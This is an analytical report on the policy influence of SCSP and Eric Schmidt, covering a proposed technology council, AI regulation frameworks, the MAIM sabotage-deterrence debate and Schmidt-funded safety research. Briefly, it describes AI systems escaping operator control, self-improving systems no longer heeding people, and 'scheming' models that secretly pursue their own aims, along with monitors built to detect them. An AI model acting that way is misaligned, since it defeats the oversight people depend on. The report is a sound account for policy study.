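The proposed Technology Competitiveness Council is a good test of SCSP's influence because SCSP supported it for years and Congress turned the idea into a bill. The council would coordinate technology policy from the White House. SCSP later paired the proposal with one for an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare American technology with that of other countries.

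The general idea is older than SCSP and NSCAI. A 2007 law required the president to establish a council on innovation and competitiveness to advise on global trends and federal spending. The president could give the job to an existing body, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3718*.

NSCAI proposed the new council in October 2020. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that NSCAI modeled it on the National Space Council, which the vice president chaired. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) then included a draft executive order so that a president could create the council without waiting for Congress.

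In June 2022 Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a House bill to create the council, with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. *H.R. 8027* (2022) follows the commission's draft very closely.

| Provision | NSCAI's draft order (2021) | House bill (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Vice president as chair, 15 other named officials, and anyone the chair adds | The same people in the same order |
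| Functions | Five, including writing a national technology strategy and matching budgets to it | The same five, almost word for word |
| Contents of the yearly strategy | Nine elements, from a review of export controls to programmes for skilled workers | The same nine |
| Outside advice | A committee with up to 16 members appointed by the president | No committee |
| Legal basis | An executive order, which a later president could cancel | A law, which only Congress could repeal |

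Both texts, for instance, describe the council as a "forum for balancing national security, economic, and technology considerations". Ripon Advance's *Bacon sponsors bill establishing Executive Branch-level tech council* reported that Bacon's staff said the idea came from the commission. *Lawmakers propose Technology Competitiveness Council to champion US innovation* (Albon, 2022) also traced the bill to NSCAI's final report. Neither article credited SCSP, which was then eight months old.

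The bill went to the House science committee and never left it. Later that month, Bacon offered the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54* (2022) repeats a slip from the original, which at one point calls the body the "National Technology Council". The amendment did not create the council either, and LegiScan's *US HB8027* (2022) lists the original bill as dead.

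The idea for the Office of Global Competition Analysis came from the Senate. In Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2022), three senators complained that the Pentagon compared American tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but no federal body did the same for AI or quantum computing. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *American Technology Leadership Act of 2022* (2022), already used the office's name when they introduced it on 9 June, four days before the House bill.

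In September 2022 SCSP wrote that the country lacked a hub for technology strategy and that "several viable options exist", but it had not yet chosen one. Late that year, after its staff had scored four possible arrangements, its panel report recommended the council and the office together. The council would make policy and the office would supply the analysis. SCSP's staff may have discussed these ideas with congressional aides earlier, but SCSP published its recommendation months after both bills.

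The senators tried again in June 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023) would have created the office, let it request information from any federal agency, and authorised $20 million for its first year. It did not include the council. This time SCSP's leader, Bajraktari, publicly supported the plan, saying in Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Young, Warner Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2023) that the United States must create such an office. An expert from Georgetown's CSET also argued for better monitoring of technology.

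The senators' announcement called Bajraktari the head of both SCSP and the "SCSP Action Program". The Action Program's name suggests that it is a separate advocacy body. Many American nonprofits set up such bodies because they can lobby more freely than charities. If the Action Program took over paying him in mid-2023, he could legally have campaigned for the bill, but its legal form and funding are unclear.

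The 2023 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and that October Bajraktari asked the Senate for both the council and the office. In January 2025, as the Congress that had received the bill ended, SCSP turned to Trump instead. Its *Future Tech Transition* (2025) asked him to establish the council within 100 days.

By then SCSP had changed the proposal. It now wanted experts from industry and universities on the council itself, and it wanted the council to do its own forecasting and comparisons with rivals. SCSP did not request a separate office in the memo, although the new duties suggest that it still thought nobody in government was doing that work. In a footnote, SCSP credited NSCAI with the original idea and said that its own proposal had "echoed" it.

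The 100 days ended in late April 2025 with no announcement of the council. After more than four years, the proposal had led to several bills, but the council had not been created. SCSP's own contribution was to combine two existing ideas and keep advocating for them.

### What became of the 2025 and 2026 proposals

SCSP attached deadlines to five proposals in the January 2025 memo. The dates below count from Trump's inauguration that month.

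| Proposal | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Late April 2025 | Missed |
| National initiative on "deeptech" infrastructure, such as bioreactors, new energy systems and satellite networks | January 2026 | Date passed; no known initiative under that name |
| Security and intellectual property guide for start-ups, small businesses and researchers | January 2026 | Date passed; no known guide that matches the proposal |
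| Pilot innovation zones in five regions | January 2027 | One month left |
| 50% more funding for AI in science | January 2030 | Too early to judge |

Even though these proposals have dates, it is hard to tell whether the government has carried them out. It already pays for energy research and satellite networks, so an official could describe existing programmes as a deeptech initiative. The funding target is a 50% increase with no stated baseline, so nobody can calculate the amount required.

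SCSP's other aims are even vaguer. In its February memo *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), SCSP asked the government to reorganise and expand its manufacturing programmes and to promote new technology through national policies. Almost any administration could claim to be doing this. SCSP also recommended a national robotics strategy in early 2025. Its robotics commission's preliminary report and its proposals on AI diffusion and distillation all date from October 2026 and are too recent to judge fairly.

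In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan and three executive orders. The orders sped up permits for data centres, promoted American AI abroad and required ideological neutrality in AI the government buys. In *Winning the AI Race*, SCSP wrote that the administration's position "aligns closely" with its own recommendations, including those it had sent to the White House science office.

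### How much influence SCSP can claim

The House bill shares wording with NSCAI's work, which is the clearest public sign that the commission influenced it. SCSP can claim some of the credit only because many of its staff had worked for the commission, so the bill is not evidence that SCSP has influence as a private organisation.

SCSP's published recommendation came too late to have influenced the 2022 bills. SCSP did send its advice to the White House before the Action Plan appeared, so it may have influenced the plan. But the science office had asked the public for comments, and SCSP was one of many organisations that wanted faster AI development. The administration was already removing regulatory barriers and did not need SCSP to persuade it. The claim of close alignment may well be true, but to show influence, SCSP would need to identify a passage that changed because of its advice.

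Staff can also carry ideas into government when they change jobs. The strongest case would be an SCSP analyst who wrote a proposal and then took a government job carrying it out. The best-documented moves are into SCSP. SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari* lists his earlier posts at the Pentagon and as chief of staff to a national security adviser. According to SCSP's *Who We Are*, its associate director for defence came from a defence lobbying firm. Such people know whom to call and how Congress works, which explains some of SCSP's access but not what officials do with its advice.

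The main rival explanation is that Washington already agreed with SCSP. The Washington Times (2023) linked the second Senate bill to Schumer's plans for legislation on competition with China, and noted that Senator Young had worked with him on such legislation since 2020, before SCSP existed. Zhang (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, found that competition with China had become a structural part of Congress's agenda. Measures that mentioned China made up a larger share of legislation in the second half of 2025 than in the first, even as the total number of new bills fell.

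Other prominent groups have reached similar conclusions. A Council on Foreign Relations (2025) task force warned that China was trying to dominate key technologies and was spending twice as much as the United States on quantum technology. The task force's leaders included a former Democratic commerce secretary, a former deputy treasury secretary and the chief executive of Lockheed Martin. Congress would probably have considered many of the same policies even without SCSP.

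SCSP's claim of access is well supported, since senators, regulators and company executives regularly attend its events. It has also kept NSCAI's unfinished proposals in front of two administrations. It may have helped make the language of technological competition more common, but so many others use that language that SCSP's contribution can't be measured. The council's history provides no evidence that SCSP changed a law.

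Private correspondence might reveal influence that is missing from public documents. Federal agencies may have to release their copies of SCSP's emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but Congress is exempt, so any private advice to the senators behind the 2022 and 2023 bills could stay hidden unless they published it.

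## What SCSP and Schmidt say about AI risk

SCSP sees AI risk mainly as a job for existing regulators, and wants them to concentrate on the uses of AI that matter most. Schmidt, its chairman, talks more often about dangers that no existing regulator covers, such as systems that improve themselves or help terrorists make weapons. Both want the United States to lead in AI, but in early 2025 they gave the government conflicting advice about superintelligence.

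### Who should regulate AI

SCSP set out its position in its first major report, in 2022. It wanted the government to regulate AI sector by sector, give existing regulators more resources, focus on uses with large consequences, and rely on voluntary measures as well as law. The case for regulating by sector is that the harm a fault does depends on where the AI is used. A chatbot that invents facts is more dangerous in a hospital than in a video game, and health regulators already understand hospitals.

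Under this approach, however, each regulator might define a "large consequence" differently. SCSP's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023) therefore considered a new central authority that would set common criteria, receive AI tools for review and pass them to the right regulator. The memo compared three places to put this authority.

| Location | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
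| A new independent agency | Gathers expertise in one place and can see across sectors | Costs the most, takes longest to set up and may draw decisions away from the agencies that know each sector |
| An office in an existing body, such as the Commerce Department | Costs less and can use the host's legal powers | The host's older priorities may shape its work, and other agencies may not see it as neutral |
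| An office in the Executive Office of the President | Offers neutral ground for coordinating agencies | Cannot regulate directly or bind independent agencies |

SCSP also compared four ways to staff the authority. A permanent staff would have the fewest conflicts of interest but would be expensive and might lose touch with the industry. Fellows on short appointments would know the latest technology but might go back to competitors of the companies whose products they had reviewed. Part-time contractors would cost less but might not have enough time for complex reviews. A federally funded research centre would keep its knowledge over the years, though it might not save money. SCSP chose none of these options and warned that under most of them the sector regulators might approve the central body's work without scrutiny.

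Schmidt was more sceptical, telling a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2023 that the United States was unlikely to create a dedicated AI regulator. He told NBC the same month that companies should set the first limits, because nobody in government understood the technology well enough. In another 2023 memo, on generative AI, SCSP suggested that the government eventually consider a central authority to handle problems that cut across sectors. It also proposed a G20 forum on AI risk, partly to limit malicious use by non-state groups.

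### Scoring an AI system's harms and benefits

SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023), released in November, turns SCSP's principle about large consequences into a procedure to help regulators decide which uses of AI deserve attention. "We cannot, nor should we, regulate every AI use case," SCSP's Rama Elluru said in the organization's announcement. According to Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023), SCSP and the laboratory worried that the risk categories in the European Union's draft AI Act were too rigid and ignored benefits.

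A regulator first asks whether a use has any foreseeable harm or benefit large enough to matter. If so, it examines ten categories of harm, such as physical injury, loss of privacy and manipulation, alongside ten matching categories of benefit. It scores each specific harm from 1 to 5 on four measures of severity (scale, scope, duration and whether some groups suffer more than others) and four of likelihood (probability, frequency, how hard the problem is to detect and how hard it is to opt out). The suggested formula is:

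harm magnitude = (severity scores ÷ maximum severity) × (likelihood scores ÷ maximum likelihood)

Benefits work the same way, except that likelihood has only two measures, probability and frequency.

Suppose a company wants hospitals to use an AI system that reads chest scans for cancer without a radiologist. The scores below are invented to show the method.

| Outcome | Severity or impact | Likelihood | Magnitude |
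|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: the system misses a tumour | 5 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 15 out of 20 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 12 out of 20 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |
| Benefit: the system finds tumours earlier | 5 + 4 + 5 + 2 = 16 out of 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 out of 10 | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |

The benefit is larger than the harm, but the regulator would probably still classify the system as highly consequential, because that classification covers large benefits as well as large harms. The regulator would then decide whether to encourage the system, require safeguards or ban it. The framework has no rule for that decision. Under the framework, regulators should record their reasoning, publish a register of their assessments and reassess when circumstances change.

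One suggested method averages the scores of all the specific harms in a category, which can hide a serious one. Physical injury has five listed harms, including damage to infrastructure and violence. If the other four got the lowest possible score, 0.04 each, the category's average would be only 0.12, even though the risk of missed tumours had not changed. Regulators can avoid this by giving some harms more weight or by acting on a single serious one. According to the framework, a score of 4 does not mean exactly twice as much as a 2, yet its formula adds and multiplies the scores as if they were exact quantities. It also leaves the thresholds blank, so a regulator could choose them after seeing the results.

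A bigger limitation is that the framework assesses a particular use, while a frontier model has thousands. None of its ten categories of harm covers an AI system escaping its operators' control, although a regulator could record any resulting injuries under physical harm. The thresholds Schmidt proposed to the Senate that autumn would instead depend on what a model could do, so they could apply before anyone had put it to a particular use.

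### SCSP's advice on general intelligence

In January 2025, SCSP advised the incoming Trump administration on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), had the subject line "Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins" and the stated objective of American "domination". SCSP proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project. In the web version, *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, it wrote that the programmes would acquire AGI systems and applications for national security. It wanted several programmes at once, arguing that the country could afford more than one because AGI does not depend on hardware alone.

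Risk had a smaller place in this plan. The summary in SCSP's podcast series *Memos to the President* mentions speeding up AGI development and funding it first, then protecting American AGI technology and "mitigating potential threats". The 2023 framework weighed harms and benefits much more carefully. The two documents are compatible in principle, since a government could race to build AGI and still regulate how hospitals use it. But a sector regulator would see an AGI system only when somebody proposed to use it, after the race to build it had ended.

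In July 2025, SCSP welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan as close to its own recommendations. The plan directed federal agencies to consider, when awarding AI funding, whether a state's AI regulations were burdensome. It also called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. SCSP's general praise does not prove that it supported every item. The plan did not include a central AI authority, which SCSP had been willing to consider in 2023.

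### Schmidt's own warnings

Schmidt's public warnings go back to the first months of the chatbot boom. At the same conference where he doubted that America would create a regulator, he called AI an existential risk, which he defined as many people being harmed or killed. He had in mind software flaws that AI might discover and new kinds of biology. In an October 2023 Financial Times article, he and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, proposed an international panel on AI safety. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments but does not make policy.

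Schmidt's concern about self-improving systems became more specific in December 2024, when he told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". In the same interview he said that China had caught up remarkably fast and that the United States needed to stay ahead. He did not explain how the United States could stay ahead if it unplugged its best system. At an SCSP event in April 2025 he described what he called the "San Francisco consensus", the belief among people in the industry that AI would surpass all humans combined within about six years. He said such computers would no longer have to listen to people, and that society had no language for what would follow.

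Schmidt also worries about malicious users. In February 2025 he told the BBC that he feared a "Bin Laden scenario", in which someone uses AI to attack innocent people, and he named North Korea, Iran and Russia as states that might misuse it. That October he told a technology conference in London that hackers can strip the safeguards from both open and closed models.

In July 2025 Schmidt spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and called for the United States and China to cooperate, arguing that both have an interest in avoiding war and keeping AI under human control. His message differed from SCSP's that year. Two months earlier, Yll Bajraktari had called the AI competition a zero-sum game. The audience may explain part of the difference, since a guest in Shanghai has good reason to stress common interests. SCSP had also supported dialogue with China, and a government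 can compete for markets while cooperating to prevent accidents.

In The New York Times the following month, Schmidt and Selina Xu, who works on China and AI policy in his office, criticised Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI. They wrote that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive, and that companies chasing it were alienating the public and neglecting useful technology that already existed. They argued that China was concentrating on using AI throughout its economy, and that America could fall behind if it did not do the same. They objected to the fixation mainly because America might lose its lead, and gave less attention to the danger that AGI might be unsafe. Even as an argument about competition, the article is hard to reconcile with SCSP's request seven months earlier for several national AGI programmes.

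By 2026 Schmidt had less reason to believe that the United States could control the technology alone. That May he estimated that China was within six months of the best American models, which would limit what an American pause could achieve. If American developers unplugged a self-improving system, they might have only half a year before a Chinese company faced the same choice. He also complained that nobody controls China's open models, which is a similar problem because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Both points make cooperation with China more valuable for safety, which is consistent with his statement in October that the contest is not zero-sum.

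### The argument of Superintelligence Strategy

Schmidt's most detailed statement on AI risk is the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

The paper starts from three dangers: a rival state might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and people might lose control of an AI system. It links these dangers to an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. It gives the example of a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of advances would take a year. A state a few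 months behind could then face a far more powerful rival, and nobody might have time to check whether each new system was safe.

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected three existing strategies. They argued that leaving AI companies alone would do nothing about the dangers, and that a voluntary worldwide halt would be hard to verify and enforce. A government project to reach superintelligence first, on the model of the Manhattan Project, would depend on rivals accepting permanent inferiority without trying to stop it. It would also need a huge, conspicuous site that China could watch and attack. Two months earlier, SCSP had recommended several parallel programmes on the same model, which might have bought systems from companies instead of building them in one secret laboratory. But splitting the work among several programmes would have given China little reason to find a plan for American "domination"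 less threatening.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, as an alternative to a race. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM originated in this paper, although a 2025 Fortune article traced it to a book Schmidt co-wrote in 2021.

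Hendrycks and colleagues described a ladder of possible attacks, from quiet spying to open conflict.

| Step | What the attacking state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what a rival's AI project is doing and where it is vulnerable |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders to tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers to make a training run quietly go wrong |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant |
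| Physical attack | Strikes data centres with missiles or other weapons |
| Wider conflict | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

They compared covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and thought physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. The ladder is meant to let a state show growing alarm in stages, so its rival has a chance to stop before the next step.

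The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because their projects are easy to attack. A later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), gives the reasons. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily bury them. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

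The authors also want governments to make this situation more stable. They say states should tell each other what they would treat as a threat and how they would respond. States should also build data centres away from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that suggest a bid for dominance. Inspections, possibly aided by AI, could reassure each side about what the other was doing.

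The TIME op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written in the authors' voice, put the case more aggressively. It said the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against rivals' destabilising projects, and called for stronger American cyberattack capabilities. But under MAIM the threat has to work in both directions, so Washington would have to accept that China might sabotage American projects. As long as American companies lead, those are the projects most likely to alarm a rival.

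### Keeping AI from terrorists, and staying competitive

Deterrence does little against terrorists, who may have no AI project to sabotage and may not fear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed countering them with nonproliferation, modeled on how states guard nuclear material. Governments would track advanced AI chips from sale to sale and stop smugglers, perhaps with chips that confirm their own location and stop working if someone moves them without permission. Companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and build safeguards into the models, so that a vetted biologist could get expert help on viruses but an anonymous user could not.

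These measures are hard to reconcile with MAIM. Deterrence works best if rival states can spy on AI companies and break into their systems, but nonproliferation requires companies to keep thieves out. Security that stopped a criminal gang but not a major intelligence agency would satisfy both aims. It would be difficult to design, however, and someone else might steal the model from a state that had stolen it. Powerful open-weight models would defeat much of the plan, since terrorists could download them legally.

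The third part, competitiveness, is the closest to SCSP's work. The paper recommends making more advanced chips in the United States, in case China invades Taiwan, and making it easier for foreign AI researchers to immigrate. It calls for a secure supply of military drones, in which Schmidt has a commercial interest. It also proposes legal duties for AI agents, such as taking reasonable care to avoid harm, and recommends research on making AI systems follow instructions. In his review, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that society should probably invest ten times more in that research, but that present methods would not work for superintelligence.

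### Could a state detect the danger in time?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that a state can see a nuclear missile coming but may have no such warning about AI. A rival could spread its computing over many sites or hide it. Even if the data centres were in plain view, outsiders might not be able to tell how capable the systems inside were.

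The likely result is dangerous guesswork. In March 2025, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the paper's proposals in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later recalled in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they had warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

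Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named the idea. MAIM at least proposes inspections and other checks as a remedy. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger does not depend on the theory, but their remedy needs cooperation from states that distrust one another. Until those states agree to it, each must rely on spies. Covert sabotage also fails to warn a developer that blames the failed training run on its own mistakes.

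### Which red line?

Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that AI advances in small steps. If no single step looks alarming enough to justify an attack, a state can reach superintelligence without crossing an obvious line. They called this the "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answered that the paper does name a line, the intelligence recursion, which they defined as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They added that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has been willing to test the threshold.

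The difference between assistance and autonomy is hard to observe from abroad, though it is clear on paper. A company might hand over research tasks one at a time while a few people continued to approve the results. Its own engineers might disagree about when the process had become autonomous, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less than they did.

David Abecassis argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if the time proved too short. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, compared MAIM with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium, enforced by airstrikes if necessary.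 That proposal assumed states could detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone built smarter-than-human AI. MAIM depends on the same assumption, which is false if Abecassis is right about the speed.

### Would the threat be believed, and would it deter?

An attack on an American data centre could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney noted that a 2018 American policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Mazarr doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

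Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total power, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes. The escalation ladder also allows small steps before large ones. But they cite American cyber policy to show that vague threats can work, and that policy is also a reason for China not to attack. If it protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too, and MAIM would then no longer deter the leading country.

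The RAND analysts had a different objection. They argued that sabotage leaves a state about as badly off as giving up voluntarily, since it loses its project either way, so it may as well try. Let p be the chance of reaching superintelligence before a rival intervenes, V the value of success, and C the extra loss from failing rather than giving up. Racing is worthwhile if p × V is greater than (1 − p) × C. If V is 100 times C, a 1% chance is enough. The paper they criticized implies that V is enormous, because it claims that the winner could dominate the world.

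Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined state. They argued that the racing state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger action. In the calculation, they want to lower p and raise C. That could deter a cautious government but would do less to deter one that believes its survival depends on winning.

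A disagreement about how superintelligence will arrive underlies these disputes. Mazarr expects many small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and much less useful in others, so that no single moment would give one country lasting control. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cited the MAIM proposal as an example of hype about military AI. If Mazarr and Lonergan are right, states have little reason to attack one another's laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no government can base its security on the hope that these companies will fail.

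Some critics recommend the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and prepare society for cyberattacks and engineered diseases. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favoured resilience over a race, without restricting American progress. MAIM requires data centres to remain exposed to attack, while Mazarr would hide, disperse and fortify them. A believer in MAIM could take those protections as the first sign of a bid for dominance.

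## What Schmidt Sciences pays for in AI safety research

Eric Schmidt's philanthropies have supported AI safety research through six programmes since 2022. Most of the money goes to university researchers who study why AI models misbehave and how people can test and control them. The Schmidts pay for three of the programmes themselves and share the cost of the other three with governments, AI companies and other donors.

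| Programme | Start | Money announced | Funders | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 fellowships | 2022 | $125 million over five years, partly for safety | The Schmidts | 127 fellows by October 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Late 2023 | More than $10 million | Four AI companies and several philanthropies | An initial group, then 11 grants |
| AI Safety Science | February 2025 | $10 million | Schmidt Sciences | 27 projects |
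| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | Governments, companies and philanthropies | 60 projects in the first round |
| Science of Trustworthy AI call | 2026 | Up to $5 million or more per project | Schmidt Sciences | Decisions due in summer 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety call | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | Decisions due in autumn 2026 |

Schmidt's contribution is smaller than the joint funds' totals suggest. The AI Safety Fund, AI Safety Science, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call add up to about $66 million, but only the $10 million for AI Safety Science clearly came from Schmidt Sciences alone. The announcements for the other three give combined totals, so his share of them is unclear.

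### AI2050 fellowships

Eric and Wendy Schmidt launched AI2050 in 2022 with a pledge of $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt conceived the programme and co-chairs it with James Manyika, a Google executive (Moore and Halpern, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, 2026). Fellows work on a list of "hard problems", some concerning safety and others the use of AI in science and society.

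Schmidt Sciences (2024) offered its third group of fellows up to $12 million. The table compares that group with the two since.

| Group | Fellows | Money announced | Average per fellow | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 25 | Up to $12 million | $480,000 | Two years |
| November 2025 | 28 | More than $18 million | $640,000 | Three years |
| October 2026 | 28 | Up to $16 million | $570,000 | Three years |

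Because the fellowships have become longer, average funding per year of work has fallen from about $240,000 in 2024 to $190,000 in 2026. Senior fellows receive much more than early-career fellows. According to Stony Brook University's *Second Cohort of AI2050 Senior Fellows Named By Schmidt Futures*, each of the 19 early-career fellows in the 2024 group could receive up to $300,000. If they all received the maximum, about $1 million was left for each of the six senior fellows.

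The fellowships probably account for much less than the $125 million pledge. Those for the three groups in the table total about $46 million. The American Bazaar reported that the programme had 99 fellows after the 2025 group joined, so the first two groups had 46. If those 46 received as much on average as the later fellows, the total for all five groups would be about $72 million. Fellows can also receive extra money for computing and joint projects, which may account for some of the rest, or the Schmidts may not have spent it yet.

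Only some of the fellows work on safety. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, October 2026) describes the work of Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Companies now train general-purpose robot "brains" on huge datasets that outsiders cannot inspect, and the robots can behave unpredictably once in use. Bajcsy wants to steer these robots so that they predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help when they need it. Her colleague Daniel Fried will study how AI agents can check one another's commitments in a way that people can follow.

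ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, described three more safety projects. Francis Bach, in France, plans an outside auditing system that would judge whether the evidence supports an AI system's action, or whether the system needs more information or should defer. In Germany, Sahar Abdelnabi is working on the problem of AI agents trusting one another too readily, and Maksym Andriushchenko on how to measure AI's capabilities and risks.

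Other fellows in the same group have different aims. Chris Maddison is working on the shortage of data in drug discovery, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. At MIT, Sendhil Mullainathan wants to turn patterns AI can detect into theories scientists can test, and Alex Damian studies how to train models effectively. Damian's work could as easily make AI more capable as make it safer.

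These universities and ELLIS announced 15 of the 28 fellows for 2026, and at least five of the 15 work directly on safety. If a third of the year's money went to safety, that would be about $5 million over three years, roughly half as much as the first round of Schmidt's dedicated safety programme. This estimate is rough because the 15 are not a random sample of the 28.

Dan Hendrycks, a past fellow whom Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists under AI2050, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, also supplies computing power to researchers in Schmidt Sciences' safety programme.

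### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Its corporate backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Philanthropic backers included Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long supported work on AI risk. Schmidt Sciences did not exist until 2024, so any Schmidt money in the fund before then came from Eric Schmidt's other giving.

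Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $450,000. Much of their work concerns deliberate misuse. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. That comparison matters because a model may do well on a written test of hacking knowledge without making its users any better at hacking.

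Apollo Research received money to build monitors for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The monitors are "black box", meaning they use only what an agent does and writes, not its internal calculations. A company could therefore use them on a model it rents from someone else.

The fund's independence is open to question because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, now manages the grants for research into the dangers of its members' products. The Forum took over from the fund's first manager, the nonprofit Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. A researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to embarrass a member, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

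### The first 27 projects in AI Safety Science

Schmidt Sciences announced its AI Safety Science programme in February 2025. Michael Belinsky, who led it, said that philanthropies, AI companies and governments all gave the field too little money. Schmidt Sciences also argued that existing safety tests were limited and that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute effectively. The programme therefore offered grants, computing power from the Center for AI Safety, and access to OpenAI's models.

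The grant winners hold quite different views about AI. Yoshua Bengio has warned for years about losing control of advanced systems. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is best known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book criticising exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon sits on OpenAI's board, so he would have a conflict of interest if his project tested OpenAI's models. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, named two more winners, both at the University of Illinois.

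Dividing $10 million by 27 projects gives an average grant of about $370,000. If the university charges an extra 10% of research costs for administration, about $337,000 is left for the research itself. A doctoral student or junior researcher at an American university costs very roughly $100,000 a year, including benefits and tuition. The average grant could pay for one of them for a little over three years, or three for one year, with little left for equipment.

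That is enough to run experiments on existing models, but far too little to train a frontier model. The free computing and model access matter because a few months of heavy use could otherwise consume much of the grant. Outsiders can send OpenAI's models questions and read the answers, but they cannot examine the weights, so researchers who want to study what happens inside a model usually have to use an open-weight one.

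The programme has since grown and seems to have changed its name. By June 2026, Schmidt Sciences listed nearly 60 people under "Science of Trustworthy AI", including Bengio, Narayanan, Kang and Li from the first group. The number of grants is probably lower because some of these people work on the same project.

### The Alignment Project

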